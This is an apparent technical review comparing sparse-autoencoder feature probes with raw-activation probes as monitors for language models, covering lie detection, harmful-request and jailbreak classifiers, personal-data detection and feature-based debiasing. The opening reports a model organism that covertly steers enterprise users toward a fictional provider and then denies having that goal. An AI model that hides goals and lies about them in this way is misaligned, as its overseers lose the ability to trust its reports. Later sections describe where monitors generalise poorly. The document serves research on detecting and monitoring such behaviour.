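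These results make it less likely that every type of lie needs its own detector. Many lies seem to share a signal that probes trained on narrow examples fail to learn. However, finding that signal took a large and varied set of class labels. Hollinsworth and colleagues also worked with raw activations, so their success does not show that any single SAE feature corresponds to the signal.

One of their organisms also shows that whether a statement is a lie can depend on context. When its instructions identify the user as an enterprise customer, it steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs, and denies doing so. With free-tier users it behaves normally, and it also denies having the goal. At a false positive rate of 2%, the probe flags 94% of the denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of those to free-tier users. Hollinsworth and colleagues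 suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when it is talking to free-tier users. If so, only the denials to enterprise customers are lies, but an explainer given only short excerpts could not tell the two kinds of denial apart.

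## Comparison with probes on raw activations

A team that has class labels can skip the SAE and train a probe directly on the activations. Several groups have compared such probes with SAE probes on the same data, often including data unlike the training set, which is the kind a monitor will run on in use. Nearly all of them used class labels to choose the SAE features, so their results show how well these features work when they are chosen well. A detector built from descriptions alone would probably do worse, as it did in AxBench.

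### What an SAE could lose or gain

An SAE's reconstruction leaves out part of the activation. If $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction of $x$, a raw-activation probe's score, apart from its constant, is

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot c + \sum_i z_i\,(w \cdot d_i) + w \cdot (x - \hat{x})$$

An SAE probe can reproduce the first two terms by giving each feature $i$ the weight $w \cdot d_i$. It has no direct access to the last term, which depends on the reconstruction error. If the SAE has no feature for a rare harm, much of the evidence of that harm may be in the last term.

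A detector that uses a single feature has even less freedom, because its weights come from training the SAE. Before the encoder sets negative values to zero, the feature's activation is $e_i \cdot x + b_i$, which has the same form as a raw-activation probe's $w \cdot x + b$. A probe trained with class labels can use any direction, including the feature's, so on a single token the feature can outperform the probe only if training on the labelled examples gives the probe a worse direction.

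A probe on raw activations can easily overfit when examples are scarce. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can separate almost any 4,097 examples without error, even if their class labels are random. Logistic regression usually limits this overfitting by penalising large weights. An SAE probe with 16 features has only 17 numbers to fit, and if the features stand for concepts such as threats and weapons, it should be less likely to overfit. However, a team that picks those 16 from 131,000 features using the same few examples may pick some that fit by chance.

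Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this theory in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025). They distinguish noise, which is specific to the training examples, from spurious correlations, which hold throughout a dataset but not outside it. More data removes noise but not spurious correlations. With plenty of data, an SAE probe therefore generalises better only if its features represent the real signal better than the spurious correlations. In hindsight, the researchers saw little reason to expect this, because an SAE may represent both equally well. For example, if every threat in the training data ended with an exclamation mark, a feature for exclamation marks would appear to detect threats well.

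### Bioweapons prompts and harmful requests

In 2024 Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained probes on SAE features and on raw activations to recognise harmful prompts about bioweapons, in work they described as preliminary. They used synthetic training prompts and SAEs trained on extra biology text, and tried last-token pooling and max-pooling.

With max-pooling, the SAE probes did as well as or slightly better than the raw-activation probes on synthetic prompts. The gap was widest on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in formats such as base64, where the SAE probe had an AUROC of 0.96 and the raw-activation probe 0.90. But on prompts written by people, raw activations from Claude 3 Sonnet did slightly better than features, and using the last token worked better than max-pooling.

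Max-pooling gives the classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt. Bricken and colleagues think this may have caused the classifier to overfit to the synthetic text. If so, results on the human-written prompts better indicate how a monitor would perform.

Another experiment tested whether the SAE had lost useful information. Where probes on features did worse than probes on raw activations, adding the reconstruction error to the features closed the gap. Surprisingly, a probe on the error alone did about as well as one on the features. One possible reason is that the sparsity penalty shrinks feature activations. If a feature's activation should be 5 and the SAE gives it 4, a fifth of the feature's contribution stays in the error, where a probe can still detect it.

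Smith and colleagues set a harder test of generalisation, using probes on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to detect whether a user wanted something harmful. The 4,046 training examples were a mix of harmful requests and harmless instructions. The researchers put some of the harmful requests inside jailbreaks and paired some harmful-looking text with innocent tasks, such as counting its words. The 3,850 out-of-distribution examples came from other datasets and used different jailbreaks and different innocent tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals.

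The raw-activation probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 out of distribution. Single features could not fit the training set. SAE probes with about 20 features fit it and classified new examples of the same kind almost perfectly, but they did distinctly worse out of distribution, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. SAEs fine-tuned on chat data closed only about half the gap.

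To see how much information the SAEs had lost, Smith and colleagues trained probes on the reconstructed activations $\hat{x}$. The table shows how far AUROC fell compared with probes on the original activations:

| SAE | Training data | Test data of the same kind | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

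A probe with an AUROC of 0.999 misranks about one in 1,000 pairs of examples. A drop of 0.048 raises that to about one in 20. A team that tested only on familiar prompts would have concluded that using the SAE barely reduced performance.

The comparison was slightly unfair to the SAE probes. The team had already used SAE features to find and remove formatting differences between harmful and harmless examples, which the raw-activation probe might otherwise have relied on. These results, together with similar ones from other groups, led the team to give SAE research lower priority.

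A score of 0.999 also suggests that the task was easy. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) describes a stricter test with 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. These covered harmful requests, jailbreaks, ordinary prompts and prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material such as emails. Fomin trained classifiers on all but one dataset and tested them on the one left out. On Llama 3.1 8B, the raw-activation probe had an AUROC of 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. On the left-out datasets, its AUROC was 0.912 and the SAE probe's was 0.838.

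The raw-activation probe used layer 31, and the SAE probe used layer 27. This difference probably does not explain the gap between them, because a raw-activation probe on layer 27 was slightly more accurate on unseen datasets than the one on layer 31.

Eleven of Fomin's datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier could do well in training just by recognising which dataset an example came from. The SAE did not prevent this. Depending on the model, between 28% and 44% of the top features got their weight from particular datasets.

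### A test on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features with probes on raw activations, using 113 datasets. The tasks included spotting front-page headlines and ungrammatical sentences. They used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes.

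They measured how much a practitioner would gain by adding SAE probes to existing methods. For each dataset, they trained five kinds of classifier on raw activations, selected the best one on validation data and recorded its AUROC on separate test data. They then repeated the selection with SAE probes among the candidates. This avoids the common mistake of trying many SAEs and reporting whichever happens to do best on the test data.

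It needs validation data that resemble the test data. When class labels were wrong or the data had shifted, the researchers therefore compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression on raw activations.

| Condition | Range tested | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ample, balanced data | Up to 1,024 training examples | Slightly lower average AUROC |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
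| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% positive | No average gain |
| Wrong class labels | Up to half of them flipped | No average gain |
| Shifted data | Eight datasets with changes such as translation or altered names | Often worse than raw activations |

In the tests with scarce data or imbalanced classes, the procedure selected SAE probes for up to 40 datasets, where they scored best on the validation data. However, they did not raise average performance on the test data.

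On one of the shifted datasets, the feature that fires on "living room" but not on its French equivalent had an AUROC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 after translation. Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs published between 2023 and 2024. The newer ones did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Pooling

The tests on 113 datasets used only the last token, so they depended on information from earlier tokens being carried forward to it. Smith and colleagues found that using only the last token lowers performance only slightly when detecting harmful intent, perhaps because the model gathers information about the request at the token that ends the user's turn. A threat in the middle of a long message may be represented more weakly at the last token.

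Max-pooling suits features better than raw activations. The maximum of feature 20,417 over a message is the strength of its strongest response to any token. A single number in a raw activation usually has no such meaning, and the maxima of different numbers may come from different tokens. Suppose that activations have just two numbers and that a probe's score is the first minus the second:

| Message | Activations of its two tokens | Highest token score | Score after max-pooling each number |
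|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | (4, 1) and (0, 5) | 3 | −1 |
| No threat | (4, 5) and (1, 1) | 0 | −1 |

Max-pooling turns both messages into (4, 5), so a classifier given the pooled values can't tell them apart. Scoring each token first and then taking the highest score preserves the difference.

Kantamneni and colleagues point out that Bricken and colleagues max-pooled raw activations number by number, which worked poorly in their own tests. As a stronger baseline, they trained attention-pooled probes, which compute

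$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(v \cdot x_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{\exp(q \cdot x_t)}{\sum_s \exp(q \cdot x_s)}$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$. The probe learns the vector $v$, which scores each token, and the vector $q$, which determines how much each token counts.

When every method used only the last token, SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. In a test on 60 of the datasets, max-pooling the features raised that share to 19.6%, but adding attention-pooled probes to the baselines cut it to 8.7%. In a post about the paper, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels write that SAE probes repeatedly looked promising during the project until the researchers found a better baseline.

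*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* makes a similarly uneven comparison. Its SAE probes add up each feature's activity over all tokens and record whether the total exceeds 1, while its raw-activation probes use only the last token. The SAE probes beat the raw-activation probes and reached F1 scores above 0.8 on tasks that included detecting jailbreaks and toxic text in several languages. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against attributing the whole disagreement with Kantamneni and colleagues to pooling, since the two studies also differ in their data and feature selection.

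Tillman and Mossing (2025), at OpenAI, also found that probes on max-pooled SAE features did better than probes on raw activations, whether the raw activations were max-pooled or taken from the last token. Their paper, *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, used a version of GPT-4o and four tasks, including detecting violence and harassment in passages that experts had labelled.

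When they had more computation available, they preferred what they call prompted probing. They gave the model the passage with a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" and trained a probe on the resulting raw activations. This needed fewer labelled examples and generalised well, but it requires the model to process each passage again.

If a monitor takes the maximum token score, one stray token can flag a whole message. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a defence against jailbreaks, instead smooths the scores of its raw-activation probes over consecutive tokens. To illustrate, averaging every three neighbouring scores gives a peak of 0.37 for a harmless answer with token scores of 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, and a peak of 0.67 for a harmful one with 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6. Taking the maximum without smoothing would rank the harmless answer higher. But smoothing would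 weaken the signal from a feature that fires on only one word of a real threat.

### Personal data, and why the studies disagree

Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, has reported a clear success for SAE probes in commercial use. Its *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a detector for personal data in messages to an AI agent run by Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. Llama 3.1 8B processes each message alongside the main model, and a classifier marks the tokens in any name, address, phone number or email address.

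Goodfire trained the classifiers on synthetic messages to avoid using customers' personal data, then tested them on real messages. The SAE probes had higher recall than the raw-activation probes, including attention probes, and generalised much better to the real messages. They were also less affected by wrong class labels, and Rakuten chose to deploy them.

A fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, matched the SAE probes at finding the exact boundaries of each item and beat them on a looser measure that required finding only half of an item's tokens. Goodfire argues that probes are still useful because a company can add new ones without retraining a model. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result, and outsiders cannot easily repeat the test because the real messages contain customers' data.

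The table sets out what the main studies compared:

| Study | Task | Tokens read for features | Tokens read for raw activations | Better on unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | Bioweapons prompts | Last, or maximum over all | Last, or maximum over all | Features on translated and encoded prompts, raw activations on human-written ones |
| Smith and colleagues | Harmful intent | Mainly maximum over all | Mainly maximum over all | Raw activations |
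| Fomin | Malicious prompts | Last | Last | Raw activations |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Eight varied tasks | Last | Last | Usually raw activations |
| Goodfire | Personal data | Each separately | Each separately, or attention-pooled | Features |

A weak baseline may explain part of Anthropic's result, but it is a less convincing explanation for Goodfire's, because Goodfire tested attention probes with many settings. Goodfire suggests that its shift from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than the shifts in earlier studies. Its SAE may also split features less, because it has only eight times as many features as the activation has dimensions, compared with 32 times in most earlier work.

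Language may also affect the comparison. Many of the messages are in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support, whereas Goodfire trained its SAE on both English and Japanese. On English text alone, the raw-activation probes did better. The Anthropic result also involved translation. However, the "living room" feature failed in French, so SAE features do not always work across languages.

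The kind of concept being detected probably matters too. A few tokens are usually enough to recognise a phone number, and an SAE may well have a feature for one. Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent may not reduce to a few simple concepts, because it depends partly on the labeller's judgement. A raw-activation probe can combine weak evidence from many more directions than a probe with 20 features can.

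Raw-activation detectors can also generalise badly. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) tests detectors for attacks on models that read both images and text. One raw-activation detector was almost perfect on the kind of data it was trained on, but its average precision fell to about 70% on other kinds. A team therefore needs to test both methods on the kinds of data it expects to encounter after training.

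### Few harmful examples, or none

Feature descriptions are most attractive when a team has very few examples of a harm. But the team usually has plenty of harmless text, which a raw-activation probe can use.

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained several kinds of probe, including SAE probes, on one to ten positive examples. The tasks were detecting spam emails with Gemma 2 9B and detecting dishonest answers from Llama 3.3 70B. They compared training on equal numbers of positive and negative examples with training on all the negatives they had, 1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty. For the linear and SAE probes, they weighted the classes so that the negatives did not outweigh the positives. With five spam emails and 1,750 ordinary ones, for example, each spam email counts 350 times as much as an ordinary one.

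For the five best probes, the extra negatives raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. Recall at a false positive rate of 1% rose by 9 percentage points on spam and 3 on dishonesty. With 50 or more positives, the gain in AUROC almost disappeared.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o mini write new spam emails based on the real ones. Doubling the number of positives this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Adding ten or twenty times as many usually made the probes worse, probably because they learned the style of the generated text, but SAE probes kept improving.

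Ten examples may not be enough for every harm. Spam is a simple concept for a language model, and the researchers kept only emails that Gemma had classified correctly. When they tested the spam probes on text messages, the extra negatives slightly raised AUROC but lowered recall.

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* goes further and trains on safe text alone. One of its methods, FreqMask-KM, computes the SAE features of each safe example, sorts the examples into clusters and keeps the features that fire most often. It then scores a new text by

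$$s = \sum_{j \in M} |z_j - \mu_j|$$

where $M$ is the set of features it kept, $z_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ on the new text, and $\mu_j$ is that feature's average in the nearest cluster. A high score means that the text is unlike the safe examples. The method does not use descriptions.

The paper gives average AUROCs for five models with at least eight billion parameters, on harmful requests, hateful language and jailbreaks:

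| Detector trained on safe text | Input | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CVDD | Raw activations | 0.692 |
| CVDD | SAE features | 0.806 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Raw activations | 0.893 |
| Gaussian mixture | Raw activations | 0.903 |
| FreqMask-KM | SAE features | 0.904 |
| LearnedMask-LoRA | SAE features | 0.909 |

The best feature-based methods scored hardly any higher than strong detectors on raw activations. On raw activations, the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how much safe text varies in each direction, reached an AUROC of 0.893. A Gaussian mixture, which models safe text as several overlapping clouds of points, reached 0.903. Switching from raw activations to features raised the AUROC of CVDD, which measures the distance to the nearest cluster centre, from 0.692 to 0.806, but CVDD is a weak detector.

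All of these detectors did worse than a raw-activation probe trained with class labels, which scored between 0.972 and 0.993 on the same five models. At a false positive rate of 5%, that probe detected 91% to 96% of the harmful examples, compared with 26% to 68% for FreqMask-KM.

A detector trained only on safe text also tends to flag anything unfamiliar. When the researchers added two new kinds of harmless text to the test, the AUROC of FreqMask-KM fell to between 0.27 and 0.75 across six models, worse than guessing on three of them. To fix this, they adjusted the scores in each cluster using 1% of the harmful data and 1% of the new harmless data as labelled examples. LearnedMask-LoRA, which adapts the SAE to each cluster, then scored between 0.976 and 0.990, slightly better than the supervised raw-activation probe on every model.

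That result favours features, but the adjustment still needs many labelled examples. For Llama 3 8B, a single cluster contained more than 60,000 harmful examples, so 1% of all the harmful data was more than 600. A company with ten real cases of a rare harm could not make the same adjustment.

### The cost of each method

Training an SAE takes far more compute than training a probe. Tillman and Mossing trained their SAE, which has about half a million features, on activations from 136 billion tokens of general text and 7.7 billion tokens of chat. The training set in the harmful-intent study had 4,046 prompts. If those averaged 500 tokens each, the total would be about two million tokens, roughly 70,000 times fewer. A team can avoid most of this training if someone has published a suitable SAE for its model. It can also reuse one SAE for many detectors, since each new detector needs only a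 new selection of features.

The main cost of a raw-activation probe is collecting labelled examples. Synthetic examples can be very cheap, as in AxBench, but experts' time is expensive. A detector built from feature descriptions removes the need for labelled examples only in training.

The amount of computation an SAE detector needs depends on the SAE's design. If each feature has its own threshold, a monitor can compute only the features it needs. On Qwen3-8B, 32 features would take about 131,000 multiplications per token, the same as 32 raw-activation probes. A TopK SAE has to compute every feature to find the most active ones, which takes about 270 million multiplications per token for a dictionary of 65,000 features, compared with about 410,000 for 100 raw-activation probes. Tillman and Mossing therefore replaced the TopK rule with a fixed threshold after training.

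Both kinds of probe are much cheaper than having a separate language model judge each message. Goodfire estimates that its probes cost 10 to 500 times less than language-model judges of similar accuracy. Its SAE probe for detecting personal data had an F1 score of 96%, compared with 51% for asking Llama 3.1 8B to find the data.

Model updates also create upkeep work. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies raw-activation probes whose weights and alarm threshold stay the same while the model changes. This matters in practice because research by Kramár and colleagues informed the probes that Google uses against misuse of Gemini. A team can detect a rise in false alarms without new class labels by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and counting how many now score above the old threshold. Measuring recall still requires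 harmful examples.

If a raw-activation probe fails these checks, the team can retrain it on its old labelled examples. With an SAE probe, the team also has to check whether the SAE still reconstructs the new model's activations well. If it does not, the team needs a new SAE and must then select the features again.

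## Using descriptions to inspect and correct a classifier

An SAE probe trained with class labels is often less accurate than a raw-activation probe, but people can look up a description of the feature each weight applies to. These descriptions can help a team find out what the classifier has learned and remove anything that should not be there.

Before the logistic function turns it into a probability, an SAE probe's score is

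$$b + \sum_i w_i z_i$$

so each active feature contributes its weight times its activation. Suppose a threat detector flags the harmless message "See you at the match tonight!!" and a reviewer looks up these invented figures:

| Description | Weight | Activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of violence | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Arrangements to meet | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Exclamation marks | 1.2 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
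| Constant | | | −3.0 |
| **Total** | | | **1.8** |

A total of 1.8 means a probability of 86%. Without the exclamation marks, the total would be −2.4 and the probability 8%. The team can now check whether the threats in its training data contain more exclamation marks than the harmless messages. If so, it can fix the data or remove the feature.

### Academic formatting and question marks

Bricken and colleagues inspected their bioweapons classifier by reading the examples that activated its most important features. One feature with a large negative weight, which pushed the classifier towards "harmless", was active on requests for academic formatting. In three of the synthetic datasets, it was active on 10% to 15% of prompts, and a strong majority of its activity was on harmless ones. The classifier had learned a pattern that was real in the data but useless for identifying harmless prompts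 elsewhere, because the formatting someone asks for has no bearing on whether the content is dangerous.

The researchers then set the feature to zero and retrained the classifier. Performance fell on most of the datasets and did not change on the human-written prompts. The synthetic test sets probably contained the same correlation as the training data, so the drop does not show that removing the feature was a mistake. A team using only those test sets would have put the feature back. The raw-activation classifier had the same weakness, but nobody could have seen it from the weights.

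Bricken and colleagues also trained decision trees, which classify a prompt through a short series of threshold tests. The trees were less accurate than logistic regression but easier to follow. A simplified tree used only three features, all related to dangerous pathogens.

Smith and colleagues found a similar problem in their data on harmful intent. The harmful requests came from HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, both public datasets. In an early version, a feature for question marks was one of the best at telling them apart. The harmful examples were all instructions, while Alpaca contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by learning that questions are safe.

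They removed this and other formatting differences before comparing the two kinds of probe. They were unsure whether they would have noticed the question marks using linear probes alone, without reading through the data by hand. They also acknowledged that simpler methods might have worked, given more time.

Because the question marks were a property of the data, not the model, Smith and colleagues suggest that a team can check a dataset with a model that already has SAEs, such as Gemma 2, before training a classifier on a larger model that has none.

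### Wrong class labels

Inspecting features can also help to find errors in the class labels. One of the 113 datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* is CoLA, a standard collection of sentences classed as "grammatical" or "ungrammatical". Kantamneni and colleagues found a single feature that seemed to fire on ungrammatical text and had an AUROC of 0.76. When they looked at sentences on which it fired but whose class label was "grammatical", many were plainly ungrammatical, such as "He will can go" and "An example of these substances be tobacco".

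To estimate how common such errors were, the researchers had three language models judge 1,000 random sentences. The majority vote differed from the class label for 25% of them. In an earlier check, native speakers disagreed with 13% of the labels.

The 25% is probably too high. One of the five "grammatical" sentences on which the feature fired most strongly is "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did". The sentence is correct but has unusual word order, and the language models rejected it too. The feature and the models may both be responding partly to odd phrasing.

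On the sentences where the vote contradicted the class label, the single feature agreed with the vote more often than an SAE probe with 128 features did, and that probe did better than logistic regression on raw activations. This is probably because a classifier with only one feature has little capacity to fit wrong labels. The single feature was useful for finding suspect labels, but the three classifiers judged grammar with about the same accuracy over all the sentences, so it must have done worse where the class labels were right.

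Another dataset contains texts written by people and by ChatGPT. One feature separated them with an AUROC of 0.82 but fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts more often ended in a space. This incidental formatting difference was a strong cue because the probes used only the last token.

### The same problems found with an ordinary probe

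Kantamneni and colleagues later found both problems without an SAE. For CoLA, they trained logistic regression on raw activations and listed the sentences labelled "grammatical" that it most confidently classified as ungrammatical. The top five included the tobacco sentence again and "Susan hopes herself to sleep". All five look ungrammatical, so this list was at least as good as the one from the SAE feature.

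The probe's weights are opaque, but anyone can read the texts on which it scores highest. When the researchers ran the probe for the ChatGPT dataset over more than 2.5 million tokens of ordinary text, most of the tokens with the highest average scores were punctuation.

An SAE may still have an advantage when a classifier relies on several cues at once. A raw-activation probe has a single direction, so its top-scoring texts may show only the strongest cue, while an SAE probe lists each feature separately. A reader who looked only at the highest scores could also miss a cue for "harmless", such as academic formatting, which would appear among the lowest. Kantamneni and colleagues mention the advantage of listing features separately but did not test whether it leads to discoveries that the simpler method misses. They also note that SAEs are convenient because platforms such as Neuronpedia already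 have the tools for generating descriptions.

### Removing features with SHIFT

Once a team knows about an unwanted cue, the usual remedy is to add examples that break the pattern, such as calm threats and excited harmless messages. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, proposed a method called SHIFT for cases where such examples are unavailable. It has four steps:

1. Find the features that most affect the classifier's accuracy on its training data.
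2. Have a person inspect each one and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero inside the language model.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same data.

The effect of a feature in the first step is

$$\text{effect}_i = m(x \mid z_i = 0) - m(x), \qquad m(x) = -\log C(y \mid x)$$

where $C(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class $y$. If that probability is 0.9 normally and 0.5 with the feature off, the effect is 0.69 − 0.11 = 0.58. Testing every feature separately would be slow, so the researchers estimated the effects from gradients.

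SHIFT was tested on Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies. The classifier had to tell professors from nurses, but in its training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so it could label every training example correctly by using gender alone. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

The language model was Pythia-70M, which is very small. The first step produced 67 features. The researchers looked at the text that most activated each one and at the words whose probability changed most when they switched it off. They judged 55 of the features irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women. After they removed these features, the classifier's accuracy at predicting profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. The share of its answers that matched the person's gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%,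 close to the 50% expected by chance.

For comparison, the researchers used the balanced data to find the 55 features that most influenced gender predictions and removed those instead. Overall accuracy was again 88.5%, but accuracy on the worst of the four groups was 62.9%, compared with 76.0% when the features were chosen by hand. In this case, choosing features by hand worked at least as well as choosing them with class labels. The researchers could not run SHIFT on neurons because they could interpret almost none of them.

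A later post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, showed that the task had a much simpler solution. Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Mrs" from the training data, then training an ordinary probe, also gave an accurate classifier. The post also found that ten features from the model's embedding, which represents individual tokens before the first layer, did most of SHIFT's work. These are the results on the balanced test set:

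| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT, 55 features removed | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, only the ten embedding features removed | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| SHIFT, only the other 45 features removed | 84% | 58.5% |
| SHIFT, 55 features removed, then retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Gendered words deleted, probe on layer 4 | 86.5% | not reported |
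| Gendered words deleted, probe on layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% |

The original experiment used layer 4, where SHIFT with retraining did better than deleting words. But someone who only wanted a fair classifier could have used layer 1 and avoided training any SAEs.

Deleting words requires knowing in advance that gender is the problem, while SHIFT can reveal a cue that nobody suspected. Deletion also fails when no particular words carry the cue. SHIFT might fail in such cases too, since it may have worked here largely because it amounted to deleting words. Sam Marks, who led the work on SHIFT, writes in *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* (2025) that he will worry that SHIFT is "fancy token deletion" until someone finds a task where deletion fails and SHIFT works.

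The post on token-level features attributes the problem to an overly simple dataset and does not conclude that SHIFT is a bad method. It suggests using SHIFT to improve a deception probe, which would be a much harder test because lies rarely contain telltale words.

### The exchange between Marks and Nanda

In 2025, Marks and Neel Nanda, one of the researchers on the Google DeepMind study, disagreed on X about what its negative results mean for interpretability.

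Sparse probing trains a probe on a handful of features without requiring anyone to understand what they mean. Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not make such a probe generalise much better than one trained on raw activations. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, a hypothesis that is not specific to SAEs. He thought a fair test would have people use their understanding of the features to decide which to keep, as in SHIFT.

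Nanda replied that features should help with tasks people care about, and that detecting harmful intent is one. If linear probes work and SAEs do not, he wrote, "that is still a knock against SAEs". He would have been content with slightly worse performance, but took the large gap as a sign that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. He also said he had lost confidence because of several failed applications and known flaws such as absorption and low sensitivity, not just this experiment.

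Marks is right that the probes in that experiment made no use of what the features meant. But someone choosing a monitor still has reason to side with Nanda, because a monitor's value depends on what it catches, and the raw-activation probe caught more. Their views on using SAEs for inspection were closer. Nanda thought most of the promising uses of SAEs were in discovery and generating hypotheses, and said he was particularly interested in debugging tasks.

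Kantamneni and colleagues had already run a small experiment similar to the one Marks wanted, but with a language model in place of the person. They took three datasets on which SAE probes generalised badly and selected eight features for each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described the features, and OpenAI's o1 ranked them by how relevant their descriptions were to the task. On two of the datasets, keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052. On the third, identifying politicians, they concluded that the probe needed all eight features.

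In the living-room task, a feature described as technical terms in computing and engineering had an AUROC of 0.92 on the English text but only 0.45 after translation into French. o1 ranked it seventh of eight, so reading the descriptions identified a misleading feature. But the feature that did not fire on the French phrase was the top-ranked one, which was accurately described as being about living rooms, and dropping irrelevant features cannot fix that kind of failure.

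Marks later argued in *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* (2025) that if developers can observe a problem in a model's behaviour, ordinary training will usually fix it better than interpretability. He applied this to most work on building accurate classifiers. Interpretability may have an advantage when something prevents a team from collecting the right data. For example, all of a team's chest X-rays showing pneumonia might come from one hospital and all the others from another, and collecting better data might mean moving sick patients between hospitals. A classifier trained on these X-rays may learn to recognise the hospital instead of pneumonia.

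A commenter on the Google DeepMind post doubted that this problem would arise often if teams put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability. The doubt seems justified for a threat detector, since anyone can write calm threats and excited harmless messages. It is less convincing for deception, because researchers may not know whether a statement was a lie and so cannot label it reliably.

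*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also recommends testing methods on tasks with measurable results. Its examples include finding a model organism's hidden goal. Compared with classifying harmful intent, this task depends more on understanding the model.

### Inaccurate descriptions

An inaccurate description can lead an inspector to fix the wrong problem. The feature that separated ChatGPT's texts from human ones fired on punctuation, but its description was "statistical or numerical data and measurements". An inspector who trusted this description might remove numbers from the training data but leave the punctuation that activates the feature.

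A misleading description can also make a useful feature look irrelevant. Another of Kantamneni and colleagues' features identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone applying SHIFT from descriptions alone would probably delete it. A third feature, described as representing mathematical and programming notation, separated short texts from long ones perfectly and scored about 0.99 on three news-topic datasets. The researchers concluded that it was classifying the news texts by length too, which nobody would guess from the description.

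Part of the problem is that explainers usually describe features using general web text, while an inspector needs to know what a feature does in the classifier's own data. Bricken and colleagues avoided this by reading the prompts in their datasets that activated the feature. Reading examples from both classes would also show whether a feature described as "threats of violence" actually responds to the style of crime reports.

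In *Beyond the Black Box*, a recent paper on monitoring AI agents, Tatsat and Shater (2026) use descriptions more cautiously. They trained probes to predict whether an agent needs to call an external tool, such as a search engine, and how risky the call would be. On test data similar to the training data, probes on raw activations predicted the need for a tool with an accuracy of 81.8% for GPT-OSS 20B and 81.0% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 75.3% and 71.4% for probes on SAE features. Tatsat and Shater kept the SAE probes so that reviewers could trace an alarm to particular features.

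They had a language model write short descriptions of a few important features, based on the examples that activated each feature most strongly. Where Neuronpedia also had a description, they used that description "only as a cross-check rather than as ground truth". They call the generated descriptions aids to interpretation, not definitive names.

Even with this caution, the descriptions explain only some of the probes' decisions. The top features for predicting whether a tool is needed mostly concern numbers, punctuation and formal language, which could reflect requests for financial data or just the format of the dataset. For risk, Gemma's top features concern passwords and logging in. Tatsat and Shater suggest that the probe detects the likely consequences of an action. However, they assigned the risk levels using keywords in the tools' names, and the high-risk group included tools for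 changing passwords and registering users, so the probe may simply have learned that rule.

They also tested how much the top features matter by setting them to zero on ten examples per model. For GPT-OSS, removing ten features changed four of the ten decisions. For Gemma, removing 200 features changed only one of the ten. Gemma's probe uses 2,000 features, so a reviewer would learn little about why it flagged an input from the descriptions of the top five.
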